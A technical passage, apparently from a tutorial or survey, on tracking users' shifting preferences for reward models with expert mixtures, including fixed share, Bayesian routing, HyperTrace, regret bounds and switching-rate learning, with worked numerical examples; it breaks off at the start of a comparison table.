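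MiCRo's weights depend on the stated context and not on the date, so it handles preferences that vary with the situation. If a user's preferences change without the user saying so, the router doesn't adjust until someone retrains it. The heads are the useful part for a tracker, and *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use them. Its method, HyRe, reweights the heads of one network with a Bayesian update from one to five of a user's comparisons, and adds less than 1% to the computation. When Shen and colleagues reweighted MiCRo's heads this way, using 16 labelled comparisons per criterion, accuracy on RPR rose to 89.7%. Those comparisons came from the test set, which inflates the accuracy, but the result suggests that a few actual choices can be more useful than a description of what the user wants.

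### Bayesian routing between reward models

Heads on a shared model take little enough compute to run all at once. With several large, separate reward models, a developer may want to run only one per comparison. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) do this while tuning a language model. Their system, BayesianRouter, chooses which of four reward models should label each pair of responses.

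It first uses about 50,000 human-labelled comparisons to learn which reward model tends to be right on each kind of pair. During tuning, it keeps a probability distribution over how useful each model is. For every pair, it draws one random estimate from each model's distribution, uses the model with the highest estimate, and updates only that model's distribution. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, occasionally tries models whose usefulness is still uncertain.

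On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the tuned model beat its untuned starting point 63.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% when tuned with the best single reward model. Wu and Lu also replayed 2,939 comparisons with known human labels. The reward model the router chose was right on 88.2% of them, compared with 87.9% when the router didn't learn during tuning. The difference is about nine comparisons, so nearly all the benefit came from the earlier training.

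The feedback is also a poor fit for tracking people. BayesianRouter rewards a reward model when the language model's training loss on that reward model's label is low, which happens when the language model already agrees with the label. This stage uses no human choices, so the feedback would not reflect a change in what people want. A tracker can avoid both problems by computing every expert's loss on every human label.

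### HyperTrace: written hypotheses as experts

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, come closer to tracking one person. Their system keeps five written hypotheses about what a user wants, each with a weight. After the user chooses between responses, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model decides whether the choice reveals anything about preferences. If not, the weights stay as they are.
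2. The model revises or replaces each hypothesis in the light of the choice.
3. It scores every response under each hypothesis, and a Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into choice probabilities.
4. The system applies the Bayesian update to the weights.
5. If too much weight has gathered on too few hypotheses, the system resamples, keeping copies of the strong ones and dropping weak ones. It merges near-duplicates and fills the free places with hypotheses about aspects of preference that the others don't cover.

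The resampling and perturbation in step 5 take the place of a share step by keeping alternatives available when one hypothesis dominates. Unlike a share step, resampling can discard a hypothesis. HyperTrace partly makes up for this by retrieving the five most relevant hypotheses from a long-term store when a new conversation begins.

Shen and colleagues tested it on 50 PRISM participants and 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2, all with more than 20 turns of conversation. After the first 20 turns, it predicted 61.4% of choices on PRISM, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative, a running summary of the user's preferences. On PersonaMem-v2, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%.

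Much of this lead depends on parts of the method other than the update. Accuracy on PRISM fell to 54.9% without the long-term store, about the same as the running summary, and to 50.5% without step 1, which skipped 49% of turns. The full version costs 2.8 cents per turn, and a version that gives simpler steps to a cheaper model reaches 58.8% for 1.3 cents.

The regret guarantees don't carry over to HyperTrace because it revises its hypotheses using a choice and then scores them on that same choice, so the weights partly reflect hindsight. The accuracy figures don't have this problem because HyperTrace made those predictions before seeing the choice. Shen and colleagues also checked that repeated scoring gives similar results, but they say this is not evidence of calibration.

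### When no expert fits

The main weakness of a fixed pool is that regret can be low while every expert in it predicts badly. Suppose the pool contains the "short" and "long" experts, each giving its favourite 90%, and the user stops caring about length. The user now wants sources, and picks the response that cites them 90% of the time. If length is unrelated to citations, the short answer wins about half the time. Over 100 comparisons with 50 short picks, the losses are:

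| Predictor | Total loss in nats |
|---|---|
| "Short" expert | 120.4 |
| "Long" expert | 120.4 |
| Bayesian mixture of the two | 120.4 |
| Coin flip | 69.3 |
| Expert that gives 90% to the response with sources | 32.5 |

The mixture's static regret is exactly zero, and it predicts far worse than a coin.

Adding a coin-flip expert caps the mixture's loss at 69.3 + ln 3, or 70.4 nats. If the coin flip gains weight, that is a sign that no reward model in the pool describes the user. But you can't detect a merely mediocre pool this way.

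For that, the developer can regularly fit a new model to recent comparisons and test it against the best expert on later, unseen ones. In the example, a good new model would lose 0.33 nats per comparison and the best expert 1.20. After twenty test comparisons, that difference would be three standard errors. Milder failures take longer to find. If the best expert gives an 80% probability to a response that the user picks 90% of the time, the difference is only 0.04 nats, and reaching two standard errors takes about 180 comparisons.

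If the new model predicts better, the pool lacks an expert and the new model is a candidate to add. If it doesn't, the pool may still be inadequate, because a small head fitted to 100 comparisons can miss a preference that its inputs barely represent. Repeated items provide a second check. If a user agrees with their own earlier picks 82% of the time, it is possible to predict their choices with an average loss of about 0.33 nats per comparison. If the best expert's loss is much higher than that, a better expert is possible.

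Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, object to fixed sets of reward models for the same reason: someone must specify the set in advance, and an unfamiliar preference requires costly retraining. They prefer a single model that adapts to a new preference from a few example choices, without retraining. They also prove that a simplified model of this kind, a one-layer network with a fixed linear readout, can stay wrong about a new person even with unlimited examples, unless it also receives the person's response times. This result does not rule out learning a new preference from choices alone, since fitting a new model directly can still work.

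*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a full-sized version. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as it received more example comparisons. A developer can add such a model to the pool as another expert and use the user's own comparisons as its examples. The model can then represent preferences that none of the fixed experts represent, but as with any expert that keeps learning, its success depends on which comparisons it receives.

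## Running the fixed-share algorithm and what it guarantees

Even with a good pool, a tracker must be able to return to an expert whose weight has become very small. The Bayesian mixture does this too slowly, as we saw in the example of the user with the exam. Herbster and Warmuth's fixed share solves this by adding one step to the mixture's update.

### The two-step update

The tracker starts with a weight of 1/k on each of its k experts and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. When the label arrives, it updates the weights:

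1. Multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the label, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. Call the result v_i for expert i.
2. Keep a share 1 − α of each v_i and spread the remaining α evenly over the pool. The new weight is w_i = (1 − α)v_i + α/k.

The Bayesian mixture uses only the first step. The second step keeps every weight at or above α/k, which is 0.125% with eight experts and α = 0.01. If each comparison shifts the odds ninefold in its favor, as in the earlier example, an expert at that floor can catch up with the leader in about three comparisons.

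The switching rate α is the assumed probability that the best expert is redrawn between one comparison and the next. Setting α to 0 gives the Bayesian mixture. Setting it to 1 resets the weights after every label, so the tracker always predicts the plain average of the experts' predictions. In Herbster and Warmuth's original version, a switch always leads to a different expert, so each expert's share goes only to the other k − 1. The update above follows Koolen and de Rooij, who allow a redraw to return the same expert, which simplifies the mathematics.

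Because α is a rate per comparison, if ten labels arrive together, the developer can multiply each weight by all ten probabilities and then share once at a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^10, which is about 40% when α = 0.05. This shortcut assumes that the user's preference stayed the same within the batch.

The share step also makes it easy to add experts later. Chen and colleagues suggest starting a new forecasting model with little or no weight. Even a model that starts at zero receives α/k at the next share step, and its weight can then grow if it predicts well.

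### A worked example

Suppose the pool has three experts. The "short" expert always gives the short answer an 80% chance of winning, the "even" expert 50% and the "long" expert 20%. The switching rate is 0.05. The user picks the short answer ten times in a row and the long answer from then on. The weights, in percent, are:

| Labels so far | Fixed share: short / even / long | Bayesian mixture: short / even / long |
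|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 |
| 10 short | 92.7 / 5.1 / 2.2 | 99.1 / 0.9 / 0.0001 |
| 10 short, 1 long | 78.8 / 12.2 / 9.0 | 97.8 / 2.2 / 0.0004 |
| 10 short, 2 long | 53.2 / 21.6 / 25.3 | 94.6 / 5.4 / 0.001 |
| 10 short, 3 long | 25.9 / 26.3 / 47.8 | 87.6 / 12.4 / 0.005 |
| 10 short, 4 long | 10.4 / 23.7 / 65.9 | 73.8 / 26.2 / 0.02 |
| 10 short, 10 long | 2.2 / 5.9 / 91.8 | 1.1 / 97.7 / 1.1 |

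With fixed share, the "long" expert has the largest weight after three long labels. In the Bayesian mixture, which has no sharing, it takes ten long labels just to match the "short" expert's weight. By then the "even" expert has far more weight than either, because 50% is the best single forecast for a record that is half short and half long. The "long" expert doesn't have the largest weight until the twentieth long label.

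The difference comes from how much weight each tracker had on the "long" expert just before the change. Fixed share had 2.2% of its weight there, while the Bayesian mixture had about one part in a million.

This protection makes predictions slightly worse while the preference stays the same. After ten short labels, fixed share gives the next short answer a probability of 77.2%, compared with 79.7% for the Bayesian mixture, and its total loss is 3.6 nats, compared with 3.3. Over all twenty comparisons, fixed share loses 9.6 nats and the mixture loses 14.9. The best single expert, the "even" one, loses 13.9 nats, so fixed share beats every expert in its pool. Following the "short" expert for ten comparisons and then the "long" one would have lost 4.5 nats, so the switching regret is 5.1 nats.

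### Proving the bound

The proof for fixed share averages over sequences of experts, whereas the earlier proof for the Bayesian mixture averaged over single experts. A random procedure generates each sequence, with one expert for each of t comparisons. It draws the first expert uniformly from the pool. Before each later comparison, it keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws again from the whole pool. This procedure gives every sequence s a prior probability π(s).

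Let P_s be the product of the probabilities that the experts in s gave to the actual labels, each on its own comparison. A Bayesian mixture over all sequences then gives the labels the probability

Q = Σ_s π(s) · P_s.

Fixed share computes this sum over k^t sequences exactly, using only k weights. The probability of the next expert depends only on the current one, so the tracker can combine all sequences ending at the same expert into one weight. The first step of the update accounts for the new label, and the second extends every sequence to the next comparison.

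The first two labels of the worked example confirm this. Three experts can form nine sequences of length two. Each of the three that repeat an expert has a prior probability of (1/3)(0.95 + 0.05/3), or 0.322, and each of the six that change expert has (1/3)(0.05/3), or 0.0056. Multiplying each sequence's prior by its P_s for two short labels and adding the nine products gives Q = 0.307. Fixed share gave the first label a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.614, and the product of these is also 0.307.

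As in the earlier proof, Q is at least as large as any one term of the sum, so for every sequence s

total loss of the tracker ≤ total loss of s − ln π(s).

It remains to find π(s) for a sequence with m segments. The procedure can produce it by choosing an expert m times, with probability 1/k each, redrawing m − 1 times and keeping the current expert t − m times. So π(s) is at least k^(−m) · α^(m−1) · (1 − α)^(t−m), and therefore

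switching regret ≤ m ln k − (m − 1) ln α − (t − m) ln(1 − α).

Koolen and de Rooij write this more compactly. Let α* = (m − 1)/(t − 1), the fraction of opportunities at which the sequence actually switches. Then

switching regret ≤ m ln k + (t − 1) · H(α*, α),

where H(α*, α) = −α* ln α − (1 − α*) ln(1 − α) is the cross-entropy between the actual and the assumed switching rate. It is smallest when α = α*.

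The prior π is a device for building a good algorithm, and the bound holds whether or not anyone believes π. In their 2008 paper, Koolen and de Rooij warn against reading π as a belief about which expert is truly right at each moment, because experts only predict the data and don't normally generate it. A mixture over sequences can even predict better than every single sequence, in which case the regret is negative.

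### What the bound comes to

Take eight experts, 1,000 comparisons and five segments. The best switching rate is α* = 4/999, or about 0.004. The bound, in nats, has three parts:

| Part of the bound | α = 0.004 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an expert for each of 5 segments | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 4 switches | 22.1 | 9.2 |
| 995 steps without a switch | 4.0 | 104.8 |
| Total | 36.5 | 124.4 |

A high switching rate lowers the penalty for each switch but adds 0.105 nats for every comparison without one. For a user who picks their favourite 90% of the time, a perfect expert gains 0.37 nats per comparison over a coin flip. A regret of 36 nats over 1,000 comparisons would cancel a tenth of that gain, and 124 nats would cancel a third.

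The bound of 124 nats is looser than necessary because the proof ignores redraws that return the same expert. Hu's calculation includes them, which lowers the bound to 111 nats in this example. Including them makes little difference when α = 0.004.

With the best rate, α*, the bound grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If the number of segments stays at five, ten times as many comparisons raise the bound from 36 to 46 nats. With α fixed at 0.1, it grows by about 0.1 nats per comparison for as long as the tracker runs. Nobody knows α* in advance, so practical trackers often learn the rate from the labels.

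Fixed share's bounds are also close to those of the ideal mixtures from the first section. For the user with the exam, the best rate gives a bound of 8.1 nats, compared with 6.4 for a mixture over all 598 sequences with one switch. With ten experts, 10,000 comparisons and ten segments, the best rate gives 95 nats, compared with 92 for the mixture, and fixed share needs only ten weights instead of about 10^40.

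A developer doesn't have to specify the number of segments, m, because the bound holds for every m at once in the same run. The segments therefore only need to include changes where switching experts reduces the loss by more than the switch adds to the bound. With eight experts and α = 0.004, each extra switch adds ln k + ln((1 − α)/α), or 7.6 nats. If a user's preference reverses from 90% short to 90% long, the right expert's loss averages 1.76 nats less per comparison than the old expert's, which offsets the switch within five comparisons. If the preference only weakens from 90% to 70%, a 70% expert reduces the loss by an average of 0.15 nats per comparison, and offsetting the switch takes about 50 comparisons. Including a change tightens the bound only if the change lasts long enough to offset the switch. A temporary change has to last twice as long, because it also requires a switch back.

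Doubling this pool to 16 experts adds only 3.5 nats to the bound over the five segments. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) gives a different proof that allows the comparator to spread its weight over several experts, which tightens the bound when some experts are near-duplicates. If four of 16 experts predict equally well throughout a segment, the term for choosing among them is ln(16/4), or 1.4 nats, instead of ln 16, or 2.8. This helps a pool of monthly snapshots, since neighbouring months are often nearly interchangeable.

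Herbster and Warmuth's original version has a slightly smaller first part, ln k + (m − 1) ln(k − 1), a difference of half a nat here. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) notes that the two versions are the same update with different settings. Sharing with the whole pool at rate α is equivalent to sharing with only the other experts at rate α(k − 1)/k. With three experts, a rate of 0.05 for the whole pool corresponds to 0.033 for only the other experts, so published values of α aren't always comparable.

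The same paper compares fixed share with the Bayesian mixture on forecasts of hard-drive failures across a fleet. The Bayesian mixture finished about 3 units of log score behind the best single forecaster, close to its worst case of ln k. Fixed share finished 394 to 420 units ahead of that forecaster on quarterly data and 518 to 527 ahead on yearly data, at every switching rate tried from one over the number of rounds upwards. In this test, using some sharing mattered far more than choosing the exact rate. The gains may not carry over to human preferences, because their size depends on how often the best expert changes.

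### What the guarantee assumes and leaves out

Like the static bound, this one holds however the labels arise, and the experts can keep learning. It requires only that the tracker average the experts' probabilities and update on every comparison that counts towards the total.

The bound is still relative to the pool, and switching between experts that are all poor doesn't help.

The bound also covers only the total loss, which can be spread very unevenly across comparisons. In the worked example, 2.9 of the 5.1 nats of regret fall on the three comparisons right after the change. A developer who tunes a language model on the tracker's predictions during those comparisons would train it towards the old preference.

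The bound also doesn't cover responses that nobody compared. Two reward models can predict the labelled comparisons equally well but disagree about other responses. The labels then don't help the tracker choose between them, but the choice may matter a great deal once the language model starts producing those other responses.

The weights don't reliably show when a preference changed. Herbster and Warmuth state in their abstract that their algorithms "do not produce the best partition", only predictions close to those of the best partition. In the worked example, the "long" expert takes the lead three comparisons late. It can also take the lead when the preference hasn't changed. A user with a steady 80% preference for short answers has nearly a 50% chance of picking the long answer three times in a row at some point in 100 comparisons, and each such run puts the "long" expert in the lead.

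Estimating when a preference changed is a separate calculation, which can use labels from after the change. Koolen and de Rooij describe two methods. One finds the most probable sequence of experts given all the labels, and it runs efficiently for fixed share. The other gives the probability of each expert at each comparison. In the worked example, the most probable sequence switches from "short" to "long" after the tenth label. Among sequences that switch only once, from "short" to "long", the probability is about 60% that the switch came at that point and 90% that it came within one comparison of it. The estimated dates depend on the pool of experts and on α.

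### Losses other than log loss

If a developer cares less about probabilities than about how often the tracker picks the wrong response, the natural loss is 1 for a wrong pick and 0 for a right one. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues analyse fixed share for any loss between 0 and 1 in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012). The first step multiplies each weight by e^(−η · loss), where η is a learning rate that sets how strongly each label moves the weights. The share step stays the same. With log loss and η = 1, e^(−loss) is the probability that the expert gave the label, so the update is the same as the original.

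The guarantee becomes weaker. Write B for the log-loss bound, m ln k + (t − 1) · H(α*, α). For losses between 0 and 1, their result becomes

switching regret ≤ B/η + ηt/8.

The second term is new. With log loss, averaging the experts' probabilities gives a loss of exactly −ln Σ w_i e^(−loss_i), so the terms in the proof add up with nothing left over. With a general bounded loss, the weighted average of the experts' losses can exceed the corresponding expression by up to η/8 on every comparison. A small η keeps this excess down but makes the tracker slower to learn. The best compromise is η = √(8B/t), which gives a bound of √(tB/2). For eight experts and five segments, with the best α:

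| Comparisons | Bound for log loss, in nats | Best η for a 0-to-1 loss | Bound for a 0-to-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 0.54 | 135 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 0.19 | 478 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 0.07 | 1,657 |

If the loss counts wrong picks and the tracker follows one expert drawn at random according to the weights, the last column is the expected number of extra mistakes. The guarantee allows 13.5 extra mistakes per hundred comparisons after 1,000 comparisons, which is close to useless, but only 1.7 after 100,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove a better bound for cases where the best sequence makes few mistakes, and show how to adjust η and α over time when the number of comparisons isn't known in advance.

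Whether fixed share's regret bound has a square root depends on whether the loss is mixable, not on whether it is bounded. A loss is mixable if, for any weights w_i on the experts, some single prediction loses no more than −(1/η) ln Σ w_i e^(−η · loss_i), whatever the label turns out to be. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives fixed share a regret of order m ln(kt) for mixable losses and √(tm ln(kt)) for bounded losses in general. Log loss and squared loss are mixable, according to Koolen and de Rooij, while counting mistakes isn't.

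Squared loss is therefore a useful compromise. An expert that gave the actual pick probability p loses (1 − p)², so even an expert that was certain of the wrong pick loses only 1 on that comparison, whereas its log loss would be infinite. Bousquet and Warmuth show that plain averaging works for squared loss with η = 1/2 and a bound of 2B. This bound is 73 for the 1,000 comparisons above and grows only logarithmically with time.

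### Choosing training data for a language model

*Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed share to choose examples for instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. The most helpful examples change as the model learns, so a rule that picked good examples early on may pick poor ones later.

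The experts in their system, GAIA, are functions that score every training example by its predicted usefulness. Wang and colleagues generate random functions that give similar examples similar scores, and pair each function with its exact opposite. At each training step, GAIA draws one function according to the weights and samples examples that the function scores highly. It then measures how useful those examples actually were, for instance by checking whether training on them pushes the model in the same direction as training on a validation set would. The functions that best predicted the top-ranked examples gain weight, and GAIA then applies the share step.

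GAIA's guarantee has the square-root form even though it uses log loss, because it follows one function at a time instead of averaging their probabilities. A preference tracker that sampled one reward model for each comparison would have the same form of guarantee. If two equally weighted experts assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to the option the person chose, averaging those probabilities gives a loss of 0.69 nats, while following one expert at random gives an average loss of 1.20 nats.

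On sociology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GAIA reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for GREATS, the strongest alternative. These are averages of three runs with reported spreads of 1.9 and 1.0 points, so the lead may be partly luck. Wang and colleagues also tried switching rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that 0.1 gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. They take this as evidence that sharing is essential, but they didn't try α = 0, which is the setting needed to test that claim. Since 0.1 was the lowest rate they tried, the best rate may be lower.

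## Setting the switching rate with hidden Markov models

Fixed share needs a switching rate before the first label arrives, and the best rate depends on how often the user is going to change. The price of a wrong guess has a formula, which Monteleoni and Jaakkola, in *Online Learning of Non-stationary Sequences*, derived. If α* would have been the best rate in hindsight, using α instead adds at most

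(t − 1) · [α* ln(α*/α) + (1 − α*) ln((1 − α*)/(1 − α))]

nats over t comparisons. With four changes in 1,000 comparisons, α* is about 0.004. A rate ten times too high then adds 27 nats and a rate ten times too low adds 6, so a developer who has to guess should guess low. Either penalty keeps growing with t, though, which is a good reason to let the tracker learn the rate or to use a rule that doesn't need one. Hidden Markov models give a common way to build such trackers.

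### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations that depend on an unseen state. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models* (2018) describes the model's three parts: the probability of starting in each state, the probability of moving from each state to each other state (the transitions), and the probability of each observation in each state. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current one.

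Researchers have fitted hidden Markov models to human preferences. In *Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time* (2017), the hidden state is one of four types of traveller, such as drivers or bus users. The observations are people's choices of transport, and the transitions give the chance that someone changes type. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly proposes that reward models treat a user's beliefs and goals as a hidden state that changes over time. It argues that a reward model without memory can't distinguish situations that look the same but differ in that state.

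In models like these, the states are supposed to describe people, and a poor description gives poor forecasts. Koolen and de Rooij use the same mathematics, but their hidden state is the expert in force. The transitions specify how one expert may replace another, and the current expert's prediction supplies the probability of each label. Koolen uses the slogan "we do not understand the data" in a 2011 chapter of *Combining strategies efficiently*.

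### The forward algorithm

The forward algorithm computes the weights for any model of this kind. It predicts and learns from each label as fixed share does, but with one weight per state. In place of the share step, it divides each state's weight among the possible next states in proportion to the transition probabilities, then adds up the weight each state receives.

Suppose the "short", "even" and "long" experts from the previous section, which give the short answer 80%, 50% and 20%, have weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. The user picks the long answer, which changes the weights to 43.8%, 31.3% and 25.0%. How the tracker then redistributes them depends on the transitions:

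| Transition rule | Short | Even | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with probability 95%, otherwise redraw from the whole pool | 43.2% | 31.4% | 25.4% |
| Stay with probability 95%, otherwise move to a neighbour | 42.3% | 33.1% | 24.5% |

The first row is fixed share with α = 0.05, the simplest switching model. It has one state per expert and the same chance of a redraw everywhere. The second row treats the experts as points on a scale, so a preference can't move from "short" to "long" without passing through "even". Every tracker in this section differs from fixed share only in its states and transitions.

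The running time is proportional to the number of transitions. If every expert passed weight directly to every other, 1,000 experts would need a million transitions per comparison. Fixed share avoids this with a silent state, which makes no prediction. Each expert sends a share of its weight to this state, which distributes the total evenly among all the experts, so the number of transitions is only about three times the number of experts.

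The proof of the fixed-share bound works for any transitions, and Koolen and de Rooij split the resulting bound into two parts:

switching regret ≤ m ln k − ln P(the m − 1 switches come exactly when they do).

The first part covers which expert takes over in each segment. With eight experts and five segments, it is 10.4 nats for every model that draws each segment's expert uniformly from the pool, so these models can differ only in the second part, the timing of the switches. For tuned fixed share, the timing part is 26.1 nats over 1,000 comparisons, which gives the earlier total of 36.5 nats.

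### A rate that falls over time

One way to avoid choosing α is to lower it as labels come in. Koolen and de Rooij set the switching rate after comparison i to

α_i = 1 − e^(−c/i),

which is close to c/i once i is large. With c = 1, the rate is 1% after 100 comparisons and 0.1% after 1,000. The bound is

m ln k + c − (m − 1) ln c + (m − 1 + c) ln(t − 1),

or 45.9 nats in the running example. The constant c hardly matters. The best value for this example is about 0.5, and it lowers the bound by only 1.2 nats. The tracker also runs as fast as fixed share.

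That figure assumes the worst timing, with all the changes at the end. A change after comparison i adds about ln i nats to the bound, so earlier changes add less. If the four changes come after comparisons 10, 20, 30 and 40, the bound drops to 30.7 nats, which is better than tuned fixed share.

This model suits users who keep changing poorly, because its redraws become rarer over time. It makes about seven on average in the first 1,000 comparisons, but only 2.3 in the next 9,000. For a user who changes every 250 comparisons over 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 415 nats for the falling rate and 338 for tuned fixed share, and the gap widens the longer the user stays. *Learning the Switching Rate by Discretising Bernoulli Sources Online* (De Rooij and van Erven, 2009) recommends a falling rate only when the number of switches grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

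There is little reason to expect a person's preferences to switch less often as comparisons accumulate. The comparison count starts when the person first labels a response, and their life events don't become rarer as they label more. A falling switching rate better describes the experts' own learning. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2011) studies the catch-up phenomenon, in which a simple model often predicts best while data are scarce and a more complex one overtakes it later. A pool with a general reward model and a personal one that trains on the user's own labels could behave this way, and there may be no reason to switch back once the personal model has caught up.

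For such cases the rate can fall faster, so that the model gives a positive probability to there being no further switch. Koolen and de Rooij replace c/i in the formula with c · τ(i), where τ is a probability distribution over the positive whole numbers:

τ(i) = 1/ln(i + e − 1) − 1/ln(i + e).

If the switching rate falls quickly, the bound stops growing after the last switch. If the personal model overtakes once, after comparison 100, this bound stays at 12.9 nats, while the bound for the slowly falling rate reaches 16.7 nats by comparison 1,000. But the bound for the quickly falling rate is 54.5 nats if there are four changes and the last comes at the very end.

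### Learning the rate from the labels

Volf and Willems published a method for learning α in *Switching between two universal source coding algorithms* (1998), a paper on data compression. Their switching method averages over all possible values of α instead of picking one. This works out as a simple rule: a sequence of experts that has switched s times in t comparisons switches next with probability

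(s + ½)/t.

After 500 comparisons, a sequence of experts with two switches so far has a switching rate of 0.5%, and one with twenty has a rate of 4.1%. Sequences that predict the labels well gain weight, so the tracker's effective switching rate moves towards theirs.

The extra loss over fixed share at the best rate in hindsight is at most ln 2 + ½ ln t nats. This is 4.1 nats for 1,000 comparisons, which brings the bound to 40.6 nats, and 5.3 nats for 10,000. For the user whose preferences change every 250 comparisons, the bound over 10,000 comparisons is therefore 344 nats, compared with 415 nats using the falling rate.

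This rule requires more computation. Because it depends on s, the tracker needs a separate weight for each combination of an expert and a number of switches so far. Bousquet gives the update in this form in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*. The number of weights grows with every label, so the total running time is proportional to kt². This is manageable for one user, because eight experts and 1,000 comparisons take about four million weight updates, far less work than running a reward model once. A single stream of a million comparisons would take about four trillion updates.

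Monteleoni and Jaakkola's algorithm, Learn-α, reduces the running time by trying only a grid of switching rates. It runs several copies of fixed share, each with a different rate, and combines them with an ordinary Bayesian mixture. The copies share the same experts, so each reward model runs only once per comparison. Adding copies makes it more likely that one has nearly the right rate, but it also makes the best copy harder to identify. The best number is about √(2t), or 45 copies for 1,000 comparisons, with rates spaced more closely near 0 and 1. The extra loss is about ln 45 + ½, or 4.3 nats, for a total of 40.8. The running time is proportional to kt√t.

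The developer has to find this grid by numerical search and must know t in advance. De Rooij and van Erven give an explicit formula for the rates. They space angles φ almost evenly between 0 and 90 degrees and set α = sin²φ. For 1,000 comparisons, their grid has 129 rates and its bound is 42.7 nats. Another version refines the grid as it goes and doesn't need t, but its bound is 68 nats, including a constant of 23.1.

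A developer who can rule out extreme rates can do better with a much smaller grid. For example, they could run five copies of fixed share with rates of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Mixing them adds ln 5, or 1.6 nats, and using 0.003, the nearest rate to 0.004, adds another 0.2. The total is 38.2 nats, less than for any of the more general methods. If the best rate is between 0.001 and 0.1, the mismatch adds at most about 11 nats over 1,000 comparisons, and it comes near that only for a user whose preferences change about every 17 comparisons.

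Whether the switching rate is worth learning depends on the data. In the hard-drive forecasts described earlier, almost any amount of sharing worked. Monteleoni and Jaakkola got a different result when they used switching experts to decide how long a wireless device should sleep between checks for incoming data. On a four-hour record of network traffic, the best α was extremely low, and most settings of fixed share did worse than no switching. Learn-α avoided this problem without anyone tuning the rate by hand.

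A user who changes preferences only a few times provides too little data to learn a separate switching rate for each ordered pair of experts, as an ordinary hidden Markov model would. Eight experts have 56 such rates, and four changes provide evidence about at most four of them.

### Changes that come in bursts

Fixed share uses the same switching probability regardless of when the last switch happened. It treats a user whose preferences changed yesterday as no more or less likely to change today than one whose preferences have been steady for a year. That is wrong if changes cluster, as they might around a house move or the start of a course.

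The run-length model replaces the constant rate with a distribution over segment lengths. Each state records the current expert and how many comparisons its segment has lasted, and the chance of a switch depends on the distribution and that count. If the distribution is geometric, the model reduces to fixed share. A distribution with a long tail allows many short segments and a few very long ones. Koolen and de Rooij suggest the τ above, with some probability set aside for a segment that never ends.

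With half the probability set aside in this way, the bound for the running example is about 50 nats in the worst case, where the changes are evenly spaced. Suppose instead that a user has four bursts of ten changes each over 10,000 comparisons. Within a burst the changes are ten comparisons apart, and about 2,400 quiet comparisons come before each burst. The run-length bound is then 317 nats, lower than the tuned fixed-share bound of 346, even though the run-length model has no rate to tune. With only a handful of changes, the bursts have to be very tight for the run-length bound to be the lower one.

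The running time is again proportional to kt², because the tracker must account for every possible time of the last switch. Willems and Krom found a way to discard all but about log₂ t of these times (ten after 1,000 comparisons), which makes the bound slightly worse.

The same idea covers the opposite pattern, where a new preference almost never ends right away. A negative binomial distribution of segment lengths makes very short segments unlikely, and it takes little computation because it needs only a few states per expert. *Detecting User Exits from Online Behavior* (2022) also lets the chance of leaving a state depend on the time already spent there, in a model that predicts when people are about to leave a website.

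### Moves between similar experts

All the models so far choose the next expert uniformly from the pool when they switch, so switching to a very similar expert adds as much loss as switching to the opposite one. This adds unnecessary loss when preferences change gradually. For example, a user whose taste for short answers is fading will need the 70% expert before the 30% one.

If the experts have a natural order, the transitions can favour short moves. Koolen and de Rooij's drift model allows a move at every comparison. It moves a distance of δ places along the order with probability

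β^|δ| · (1 − β)/(1 + β),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that plays the part of the switching rate. If the tracker starts with equal weights, the regret against a sequence that moves d places in total is at most

ln k + (t − 1) ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) + d ln(1/β).

Suppose eight experts range from 90% short to 90% long, and over 1,000 comparisons the user's preference moves from one end to the other, one expert at a time. With the best β, the bound is 49 nats. Fixed share at its best switching rate treats this as eight unrelated segments, and its bound is 58 nats. A version in which β falls over time needs no tuning, but its bound is about 62 nats, so in this example the advantage over fixed share depends on having a reasonable β.

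Large jumps make the bound much looser in this model. Four moves between neighbours give a bound of 31 nats, while four jumps from one end of the scale to the other give 150. If sudden reversals are possible, it is safer to keep fixed share's rule for when to switch and change only how the destination is chosen. For example, the tracker might give 50% of the probability to the neighbours (25% on each side) and spread the other 50% over the whole pool. A move to a neighbour then adds at most 1.4 nats for the destination and a long jump at most 2.8, compared with 2.1 for every switch under an even redraw. The improvement for moves to a neighbour is small with eight experts, but with 100, an even redraw adds 4.6 nats per switch and a move to a neighbour still adds at most 1.4.

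The drift model takes time proportional to kt, like fixed share. Any other rule that depends only on the distance between experts takes longer by a factor of ln k. The main difficulty is finding an order for the experts. Experts that differ in how strongly they favour brevity have a natural order, but separate experts for brevity, warmth and caution don't. A poor order makes ordinary changes look like long jumps.

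### Comparing the bounds

For eight experts, 1,000 comparisons and five segments, the bounds and total running times are:

| Tracker | Bound in nats | Running time in proportion to | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
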